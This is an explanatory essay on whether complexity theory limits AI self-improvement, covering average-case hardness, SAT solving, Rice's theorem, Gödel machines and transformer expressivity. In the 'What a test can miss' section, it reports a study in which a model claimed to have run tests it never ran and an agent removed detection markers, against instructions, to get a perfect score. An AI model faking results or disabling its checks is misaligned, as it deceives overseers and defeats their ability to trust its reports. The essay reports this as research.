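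Researchers have already removed the randomness from several well-known algorithms. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test for prime numbers, decades after the first randomised ones. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a deterministic way to find matchings between two groups in time polynomial in log n, using many processors in parallel. Whether this was possible had been an open question since the 1980s. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a deterministic method for factorising polynomials modulo a prime.

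The broadest result of this kind concerns memory. An algorithm runs in logarithmic space if, on an input of n symbols, its working memory is at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. For a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, so the algorithm can store a few positions in the input but not a list of everywhere it has been. A program with this little memory can still test whether a road network connects two towns by wandering at random from the first, storing only its current position and the number of steps so far. In 2005, Omer Reingold found a method that solves this problem in logarithmic space without random choices.

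In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, since checked in Lean, that every yes-or-no problem a randomised algorithm can solve in logarithmic space can also be solved in logarithmic space by a deterministic one. According to Xie, the best previous deterministic method needed about (log n)^1.5 / √log log n bits of memory. For an input of a million symbols, that is 43 bits, compared with 20 for the new method, ignoring constant factors. The new method needs so few random bits that a program can try every combination. Aaronson calls the result one of the great conjectures of its kind short of P = BPP, and says it was never seriously doubted. It supports the belief that P = BPP but doesn't prove it, because many polynomial-time algorithms need far more memory.

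Theorists also doubt that any NP-hard problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. Such an algorithm would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" any fixed number of times, like "Is there a move such that for every reply there is a winning answer?", would then be no harder than questions with just two of these phrases. The argument relies on a theorem by Clemens Lautemann. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) recounts his proof that two such phrases can replace the coin tosses in any BPP algorithm. If P equals BPP, an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also make P equal NP.

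Quantum computers could search faster, but the time needed would still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds a marked item among N candidates in about √N steps, whereas an ordinary computer needs about N, with or without random choices. For 100 variables, this reduces 2¹⁰⁰ checks to about 2⁵⁰. Hirsch notes that Grover's method also speeds up many of the better k-SAT algorithms. Combined with Schöning's walk, it would need roughly (4/3)^(n/2) rounds, or about two million for n = 100. A quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least about √N steps, so a larger speedup would have to use the structure of the problem.

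Using random choices does little to weaken an argument that AI self-improvement will be slow because it requires solving NP-hard problems exactly. An argument for slow progress does fail if the supposedly hard task is to estimate an average over a vast number of possibilities, because a modest random sample is usually enough.

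## Ask whether typical cases are as hard as the worst case

A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that programs have found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities, although no known method could do this for every map of that size. A sceptic who relies on NP-hardness therefore needs a reason to think the instances AI developers meet are among the hard ones.

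### Levin's definition of "fast on average"

Expected running time, the obvious measure of average-case difficulty, fails because it can count the same algorithm as fast on one machine and slow on another, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the slow one adds only one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the slow input takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average. The median fails too, because an algorithm with a fast median may still take exponential time on 30% of inputs.

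Levin's definition, from the 1980s, allows slow inputs as long as they are rare enough. In Bogdanov and Trevisan's version, an algorithm is fast on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every T,

Pr[the algorithm takes more than T steps] ≤ p(n)/T^c.

For example, if p(n) is n² and c is 1, then at n = 100 at most 1% of inputs take more than a million steps, and at most one in a million take more than 10¹⁰. Finding a very slow input by sampling therefore also takes a long time.

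Cook allows that P could differ from NP while typical instances are easy, and nobody has ruled this out. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that, under standard assumptions, one common type of reduction can't rule it out.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sorts the possibilities into five worlds. It illustrates them with a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

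| World | What is true there | What happens to Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | He solves every problem with a checkable answer |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but typical ones are easy | Grouse needs about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but one-way functions don't exist | Grouse can set hard problems but can't solve them either |
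| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Grouse can set hard problems and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Grouse and the other pupils can openly agree on a problem that only Gauss can't solve |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret over a channel that anyone can read. Impagliazzo called the hypothetical world where public-key cryptography is possible Cryptomania, and thought it was the closest of his hypothetical worlds to the real one.

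Heuristica differs from Algorithmica in a way that matters for a self-improvement loop. Impagliazzo noticed that in Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think the problem up. Suppose solving a problem always takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up, it takes two days to solve. The second problem has then taken three days to reach, so it takes six to solve, and the third takes 18. Each problem takes three times as long to solve as the last, so the twentieth takes more than a billion times as long as the first. Nobody has shown that research problems behave like this, but they could even if typical instances are easy.

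Impagliazzo's other example is finding the smallest circuit for a given function. A program first has to check whether a candidate circuit gives the right output for every input, which is a hard problem. In Heuristica, a fast checker would work on most circuits but might still fail on the smallest ones, which are the ones the engineer wants.

Fortnow has since described a sixth world, Optiland, where we get the practical benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that, apart from codebreaking, he is running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. The idea is based on observing what AI and other software can do in practice, and no theorem supports it.

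### Random formulas

The difficulty of 3-SAT varies greatly with the distribution of formulas. To make a random formula, one picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability ½. If the formula has few clauses per variable, it has many solutions, and a program soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, a program reaches contradictions after setting a few variables, so it can show fairly quickly that there is no solution.

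The hardest formulas lie between these extremes, near 4.27 clauses per variable. At about this density, large random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT* (2025) reproduces a graph of the median time that DPLL, a classic search method, needs for 10,000 random 3-SAT formulas. The time peaks around the switch.

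Estimating the switch from the average number of solutions puts it too late. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. At 4.27 clauses per variable and n = 1,000, it is still about 10⁵³, because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions, though many have none.

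Physicists predicted the exact location of the switch by treating formulas like disordered materials. Ding, Sly and Sun proved the prediction for all sufficiently long clauses in *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k* (2014). Carenini showed in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* that, for every clause length from three upwards, the switch takes place over a range of at most a constant times n/log n clauses.

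### How solvers handle industrial formulas

Formulas from engineering can be much easier to solve than random ones. Branwen notes that planning problems can turn into SAT formulas with millions of variables and clauses, which solvers still handle. The same solvers can fail on a random formula near the threshold with only a thousand variables.

*SAT Solvers Is SAT Hard or Easy* (2009) divides solvers into incomplete ones, which mostly use random walks like Schöning's, and complete ones, which build on DPLL. The letters stand for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The most successful complete method, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), adds a way to learn from dead ends. Suppose a large formula contains these three clauses:

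(not a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or d) and (not c or not d)

The solver sets a to true, then chooses values for ten variables that don't appear in these clauses, then sets b to true. The first clause now has only one term that can still be true, so c must be true. The same kind of inference, called unit propagation, makes d true because of the second clause, and the third clause then fails.

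The solver now works backwards from the failure. The third clause failed because c and d were both true, and a and b together forced both of them. So a and b can't both be true, and the solver records this by adding the clause "not a or not b". It then undoes the ten irrelevant choices and returns to the point where it had set only a. The new clause immediately makes b false. Plain DPLL would only have changed b, and it could have run into the same contradiction again under each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of the ten other variables.

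Learned clauses help most when contradictions involve few variables, as they often do in formulas that describe chips or software. Researchers have observed this pattern, but no known theorem predicts which industrial formulas will be easy.

They do have theorems about where CDCL fails. *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) surveys the connection between solvers and proof length. When basic CDCL shows that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses form a proof by resolution, the rule that combined the clauses above. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A person can see this at once by counting, and a solver that works with sums can prove it quickly. Haken's bound is unconditional, but it applies only to proofs by resolution.

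Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat CDCL in practice, which fits the enormous input sizes that Szeider calculated for OpenAI's algorithm. The new algorithms are useless for solving SAT despite their better worst-case bound, and engineers rely on CDCL, which has no comparable bound.

### Smoothed analysis

Theorists have a better explanation for the success of the simplex method, which solves linear programs. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs and y tables, earns 3x + 2y, and must keep x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3. The allowed plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). The simplex method moves from corner to corner as long as earnings rise. For example, it can start at (0, 0), which earns 0, move to (3, 0), which earns 9, and stop at (3, 1), the best plan, which earns 11.

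With more variables, the region can have a vast number of corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with d variables on which a standard version of the method visits all 2^d of them. In practice, however, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). Earlier researchers proved that the method is fast on average for random linear programs, but Bach and Huiberts consider this a weak explanation of its speed in practice, because real problems have structure that random ones lack.

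Smoothed analysis keeps most of that structure. An adversary picks a problem, and random noise with standard deviation σ then slightly changes every number in its constraints. The smoothed complexity is the longest expected running time the adversary can force. With very large σ, this is average-case analysis, and as σ approaches zero it becomes worst-case analysis. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2008), first presented in 2001, proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity.

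Their first bound on the number of steps was proportional to n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰, where n is the number of constraints, d is the number of variables and σ is the size of the noise. For 100 constraints, 10 variables and σ = 0.01, that is 10²⁸⁷. Bach and Huiberts lowered the bound to d^2.75 × (log n)^1.75/√σ, or about 80,000 in the same example, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the noise to a hundredth raises this bound only about tenfold. They also proved that no simplex method can improve much on the factor 1/√σ.

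The theorem implies that instances that are slow for the simplex method depend on precise coincidences in the numbers, which small errors in real data would destroy. However, other methods solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show a way around NP-hardness.

Noise helps with some NP-hard problems but not others. In 2004 René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that, for a broad class of problems made up of yes-or-no choices, noise makes a problem easy exactly when some randomised algorithm already solves it quickly if the numbers in it are small whole numbers. Knapsack meets this condition, but unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, the travelling-salesman problem doesn't, and slightly changing every distance won't make the shortest tour easy to find on every map.

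### Why gradient descent can train large networks

Training a network to the lowest possible error is NP-hard even with three neurons, yet developers train networks with billions of weights. One reason is that extra weights make a good solution easier to find. For example, a model with two weights that has to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2 has infinitely many solutions. If both weights start at 0 and each step of gradient descent moves them by 0.1 times the slope of the squared error, the gap between their sum and 2 shrinks by 40% at every step. After ten steps, the gap is 0.6% of its original size and both weights are close to 1.

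A sufficiently wide neural network behaves almost like a simple sum, because each weight has to change only slightly during training. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues used this to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training error on a network with one very wide hidden layer, provided that no two inputs are parallel. Their theorem needs a width of at least about n⁶ for n examples, or 10¹⁸ neurons for 1,000 examples. That is far more than any real network has, though later proofs need fewer.

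These theorems don't cover the training of large language models. In the earlier example of 10 trillion tokens and 100 billion weights, there are 100 tokens for every weight, so the model can't memorise all the tokens. Developers observe that the error falls to a useful level, usually without reaching the minimum.

They don't need the minimum. For any smooth error function, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a point where the slope is at most ε within

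2L(E₀ − E*)/ε²

steps, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, E₀ is the initial error and E* is the lowest possible. If L is 1, the initial error is 10 above the minimum and ε is 0.01, that is 200,000 steps, however many weights there are. The proof doesn't guarantee that the error at this point is low. That it usually is low in large networks is an observation, with proofs only for special cases.

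The structure of the data explains another part of the success. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels, and gradient descent still fitted the training examples perfectly. The networks did no better than chance on new photographs. A large network can therefore fit data with no pattern, but it can predict new examples only if they share patterns with the old ones. Images, text and programs contain many such patterns, though nobody has described them precisely enough to prove that networks will learn them.

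### Protein structure prediction

Naam's example of protein folding shows how much can depend on which instances occur. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, each unit either avoids water or tolerates it, and the chain lies along the lines of a grid. The best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding units that aren't neighbours in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding this fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. A chain of 100 units has more than 10⁶⁶ possible shapes.

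AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted the shapes of most natural proteins in a 2020 blind test with a typical error smaller than the width of an atom. It learned from over 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with related ones in other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, for instance, they probably touch in the folded shape. The program is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

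Berger and Leighton's theorem covers arbitrary chains, but evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, because a cell has little use for a protein that takes too long to find its shape. Natural proteins are therefore plausibly easy instances of the folding problem. Nobody has proved this, and the evidence for it is AlphaFold's accuracy and the behaviour of real proteins.

AI developers select instances in a similar way. They keep the network designs that train well and abandon the others, so they rarely have to find a way to train a design on which gradient descent fails. But researchers also move on to new problems once existing methods solve the old ones, which selects for harder instances.

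### Where typical instances seem to stay hard

In some problems, the data determine the answer, but no known fast method can find it, even on typical instances. Suppose any two of a million people are friends with probability ½. The largest group of mutual friends will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. Now pick k people at random and make them all friends with one another. Finding this group is the planted clique problem.

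If k is 10,000, each member gains about 5,000 extra friends. The number of friends normally varies by only about 500, so the members stand out. If k is 200, each gains only about 100, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation. Exhaustive search could still identify the group, because no other group is nearly as large, but it would take far too long. Known polynomial-time methods need k to be at least about √n, which is 1,000 here. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can find smaller groups, but they can't derive this from the assumption that P differs from NP.

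Random k-SAT has a similar gap. *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (Kızıldağ, 2025) studies the overlap gap property, which appears in the regions where all known polynomial-time algorithms fail. In its simplest form, any two solutions either agree on almost every variable or differ on a large fraction of them. Suppose an algorithm's answer changes only slightly when one clause changes. Replacing the clauses one by one until the formula is completely new eventually forces the answer to move a long way, which it can't do in small steps without passing through assignments that aren't solutions. This rules out algorithms whose answers change gradually, but it doesn't rule out every algorithm, because parity equations have the same property and ordinary algebra solves them.

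Parity learning also shows that small networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs are just random bits. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons can compute the parity of any subset of the bits in a random 100-bit string. But Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that changing which subset the network must learn typically changes the gradient by only about one part in 10¹⁵. Ordinary gradient descent can't detect such a small difference among its sampling errors.

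Algebra gets round this only while the labels are correct. If 10% of them are wrong, a program can pick 100 examples, solve the equations as if all their labels were right, test the result on fresh examples, and repeat until a result passes. The chance that 100 labels are all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so the search takes less than a minute at a billion steps a second. For 1,000-bit strings, 1,000 labels must all be right, and the chance of that is about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵. Better methods exist, but their running time is still nearly exponential. In 2022 Sitan Chen and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn from bell-curve inputs even when every label is correct.

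### Cryptography and the RSA records

Cryptography needs problems whose typical instances are hard. RSA uses the product of two large random primes, and anyone who can factor the product can read the messages. The person who makes the key knows the primes, just as Grouse in Minicrypt knows the answers to the problems he sets. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't show that RSA is secure, because factoring probably isn't NP-hard and hard instances might be rare. Impagliazzo noted that people believe factoring is hard because decades of work have failed to find a fast method, and that no theory implies it must be hard.

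If secure ciphers exist, learning also has limits. A network that could predict a secure cipher's output from examples would break the cipher, so no feasible training method can produce such a network. But designers build ciphers so that their output has no detectable patterns, which makes them a poor model for text or for the running times of programs.

Factoring large numbers can become much more practical without a proof that factoring is easy. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said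 that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

The usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best known method on ordinary computers, shows what these records mean. For a number N, it takes about

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. By this estimate, 896 bits take about seven times as much work as 829, and 1,024 bits take about 30 times as much as 896. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. Better engineering brought the smaller keys within reach, but 2,048 bits would need a better algorithm, a quantum computer or vastly more computing power.

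Hard typical instances would slow self-improvement only if they occurred in tasks that AI research can't avoid, and an AI doesn't need to factor large numbers to design its successor. A reduction from planted clique or noisy parity to an unavoidable task would be much better evidence than NP-hardness, if it produced the kind of instances developers meet. Steeply rising running times on those instances would also be evidence, even without a theorem.

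## Find the limits that these relaxations do not remove

Many hardness theorems no longer apply if an algorithm may give near-optimal answers, have a small chance of error, or work only on typical inputs. But these relaxations don't supply data that nobody has collected, or let a step start before the one it depends on has finished. Chaotic systems also remain hard to predict. No amount of computing gives a general method for proving that a new AI system is better than the old one.

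### Checking a successor

An AI system that designs its own replacement has to find out whether the replacement is better. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no general procedure can do this just by analysing the code. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, such as whether it sorts every list correctly, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

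The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it sorts every list correctly. To find out whether a program A halts on an input i, one could write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts every list if A halts on i, and sorts nothing if A runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether A halts, which Turing proved that no algorithm can always decide. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour, including intelligence under any precise definition. If a program that never answers has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

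Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it may still be possible to check a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains. Yampolskiy lists the theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement by blind search through all programs, but accepts that programs designed for a specific goal can avoid it. A developer can reject any design that is too hard to check.

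Limits on running time and input size also make the problem decidable. If a program must answer within a million steps and its inputs have 20 bits, a computer running a billion steps a second can try all 2²⁰ inputs in about 17 minutes. With 100-bit inputs, the same check would take far longer than the age of the universe.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always halt. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes an alternative that needs less computation than trying every input. A second program checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. This works for any system that halts, but somebody has to write the checking program,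 and the defaults may make the system less useful.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a certificate for one version of a system doesn't cover the next. He applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That conclusion is too strong, because a system could keep a fixed proof checker and accept only rewrites that come with a proof that they preserve the property. It might miss many good rewrites, but it could still go on changing.

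### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical system of this kind. The machine starts with a problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings, and the goal it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now would achieve more than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

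If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still search for a better rewrite later. A proof that the present rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources, so the machine can't make a change that blocks a better one.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss many proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but engineers regularly adopt changes that work in tests without proving that they will help.

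Yampolskiy notes that Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine handing over to a successor with the same proof rules therefore can't fully justify trusting the successor's proofs.

Proofs are still practical for some parts of self-improvement. A computer can check a proof that a new matrix multiplication method always gives the right product, and timing the method can show whether it is faster on a particular chip. Proving that a change to a language model will make it better at research is much harder, because nobody has axioms that describe research well enough.

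### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent changes the code around the language model, such as its editing tools and how it plans its work, while the model stays fixed.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better one later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

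After 80 rounds, the best agent solved far more tasks on two coding benchmarks than the original had. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing software projects, and Polyglot has programming tasks in several languages. The improvements also carried over to other language models and to a benchmark that the agent had not seen:

| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
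| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon levelled off. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

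The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by scoring whole families of related agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems can also rewrite the procedure that makes the changes.

### What a test can miss

Unlike a proof, which covers every case that its axioms describe, a test covers only the cases tried. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all of 200 randomly chosen tasks.

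Picking the best of many agents also favours lucky ones. Suppose 80 agents each take a 60-task test and have a 40% chance of solving each task. The highest score will typically be about 55%, even though the agents are equally good. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the strongest SWE-bench candidates on 140 more tasks. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck.

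More tasks don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the language model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers put markers in the records of real tool use and checked whether the model's own text imitated them. One agent received a perfect score after only two changes because it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer find them. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and it happened more often when the agents could see it.

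Yampolskiy also warns that small undetected faults could build up over many generations. If each accepted change had an independent 1% chance of adding a hidden fault, the chance of at least one hidden fault after 80 changes would be 55%. Keeping old versions and repeating earlier tests can catch some of these faults, but not those that every test misses.

He regards testing a system more intelligent than oneself as an unsolved problem. Testing is easier for tasks whose answers are simple to check. A chess program can play its successor, and a proof checker can confirm a proof it could never have found. Judging whether a research plan is wise is harder because the result may take years to appear.

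Rice's theorem does not limit how fast or how far AI systems can improve themselves. People have improved AI systems for decades without proving that each version was better, and automated systems can do the same. Without proofs, though, they have to spend time testing and may keep a change that makes the system worse.

### Steps that must follow one another

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before.

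Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can do the work of one pass through a transformer whose numbers have about log n bits for a text of n tokens. Each gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

Some problems in P probably lie outside TC⁰. Suppose a text lists a few facts and many rules of the form "if a and b, then c", in no particular order, and the task is to decide whether a given conclusion follows. Applying the rules one at a time gives the answer quickly, but each deduction may depend on the one before. TC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, cannot do this for texts of every length unless TC⁰ equals P. Whether the two are equal was still unknown in August 2026, according to *On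 the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

Like other asymptotic results, this one doesn't show how long a text must be before a given model fails. For example, theorists also believe that tracking five cups through a long series of swaps lies outside TC⁰, yet a model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps take only 20 rounds, so a network with 100 layers might manage them in principle. But nobody knows a similar shortcut that works for every chain of deductions.

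A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything written so far. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T tokens raises the possible number of dependent steps from the number of layers to about T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey:

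| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomially many | exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | anything that a computer can solve |

In the proof for polynomially many tokens, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it wrote. So t tokens can reproduce t steps.

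The result assumes an idealised form of attention and shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Even a polynomial number of passes through a large network can take too much computation. Still, the result shows that a transformer's fixed number of layers doesn't stop it from solving long problems.

### The claim that language models cannot do complex tasks

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than the model performs, and that a second model can't correctly check the answer. A model with d numbers per token needs about N²d operations to process N tokens, whatever the text is about. One small model used about 109 billion operations on every 17-token prompt.

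Their count covers only one pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass still has the same complexity and the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many tasks. The first reason fails because a long calculation can consist of simple steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows. The second is right for some tasks, but it depends on how many tokens a model is allowed, and that number can now be very large. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 8.6 million in a day.

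Several of their examples stay within the limit even for one pass. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens. One pass then takes at least 400 million × d operations, while the schoolbook method needs only a million multiplications. Another example is to count the strings of k tokens that a vocabulary of n tokens allows. Listing them all takes about n^k steps, but counting them only requires calculating n^k, which is 1,024 for two tokens and strings of length ten.

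Tools weaken the claim further. A model would need at least a billion tokens to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by writing out the steps, but it can write a short program that multiplies them in about a second. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than single models.

Brute-force counts can also overstate how hard it is to check an answer. A program could confirm the shortest tour of 20 cities in less than a second, because a well-known exact method needs only about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, or 400 million for 20. Brute force would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. Checking can also be easier than solving, as with Freivalds's test for matrix products.

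Part of the claim still holds. If TC⁰ differs from P, a model that has to answer at once, without tools or written reasoning, can't follow an arbitrarily long chain of dependent steps. Tasks that need exponential time also remain infeasible for large inputs, though this limit applies to every computer, not only to language models.

Steps that depend on earlier ones limit the speed of improvement. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes almost three hours to write a million tokens, and a thousand copies can't shorten this if each token depends on the last. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make the whole project more than ten times as fast. Faster chips and algorithms that need fewer dependent steps help. Dependent steps don't limit how far a system can improve, because a slower system can reach the same result if it has enough time.

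### Data and experiments

No algorithm can learn something that its data don't determine. In the earlier parity problem, the secret is one of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of positions, and each example has a label of 0 or 1. After 90 examples, there are only 2⁹⁰ possible sequences of labels, so a learner can give at most 2⁹⁰ different answers. If all the secrets are equally likely, the learner's chance of finding the right one is at most 2⁹⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or one in 1,024. In general, with m labels and 2^k equally likely secrets, the chance is at most 2^(m−k), even with unlimited computing power.

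Noisy results require much more data. Suppose a new training method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 51%, and a researcher wants to tell the two rates apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. A test with a fixed number of independent tasks needs about 27,000 of them, and no better analysis of the results can reduce this number. If the rate had risen to 60%, about 270 tasks would be enough. A researcher who stops as soon as the evidence is clear needs roughly half as many tasks on average. Another option is to use a more informative measure than success or failure.

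Clever planning can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it may force researchers to run them one after another. Suppose a training setting has a million possible values and each experiment shows reliably whether the best value is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes 20 experiments, and none can start before the previous one finishes. If each takes a week, the search takes 20 weeks. A laboratory with enough computers could run about a thousand experiments at once, spread evenly over the range, and then a thousand more in the remaining interval. It would finish in two weeks but use about 100 times as much computing.

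Large training runs take time for similar reasons. Training the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about a week to do this. More chips would shorten the time, but each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before, so developers can't do all the adjustments at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided training, but its run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks. It worked on two agents at a time, so each of the 40 pairs took about eight hours.

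Researchers can avoid some of this waiting by using small models to predict how large ones will behave, or by reusing old results. Some subjects need no outside measurements. In mathematics a computer can check a proof from the axioms, and in games such as chess a program can create its own examples by playing itself. Researchers running a drug trial, however, still have to wait for patients to respond.

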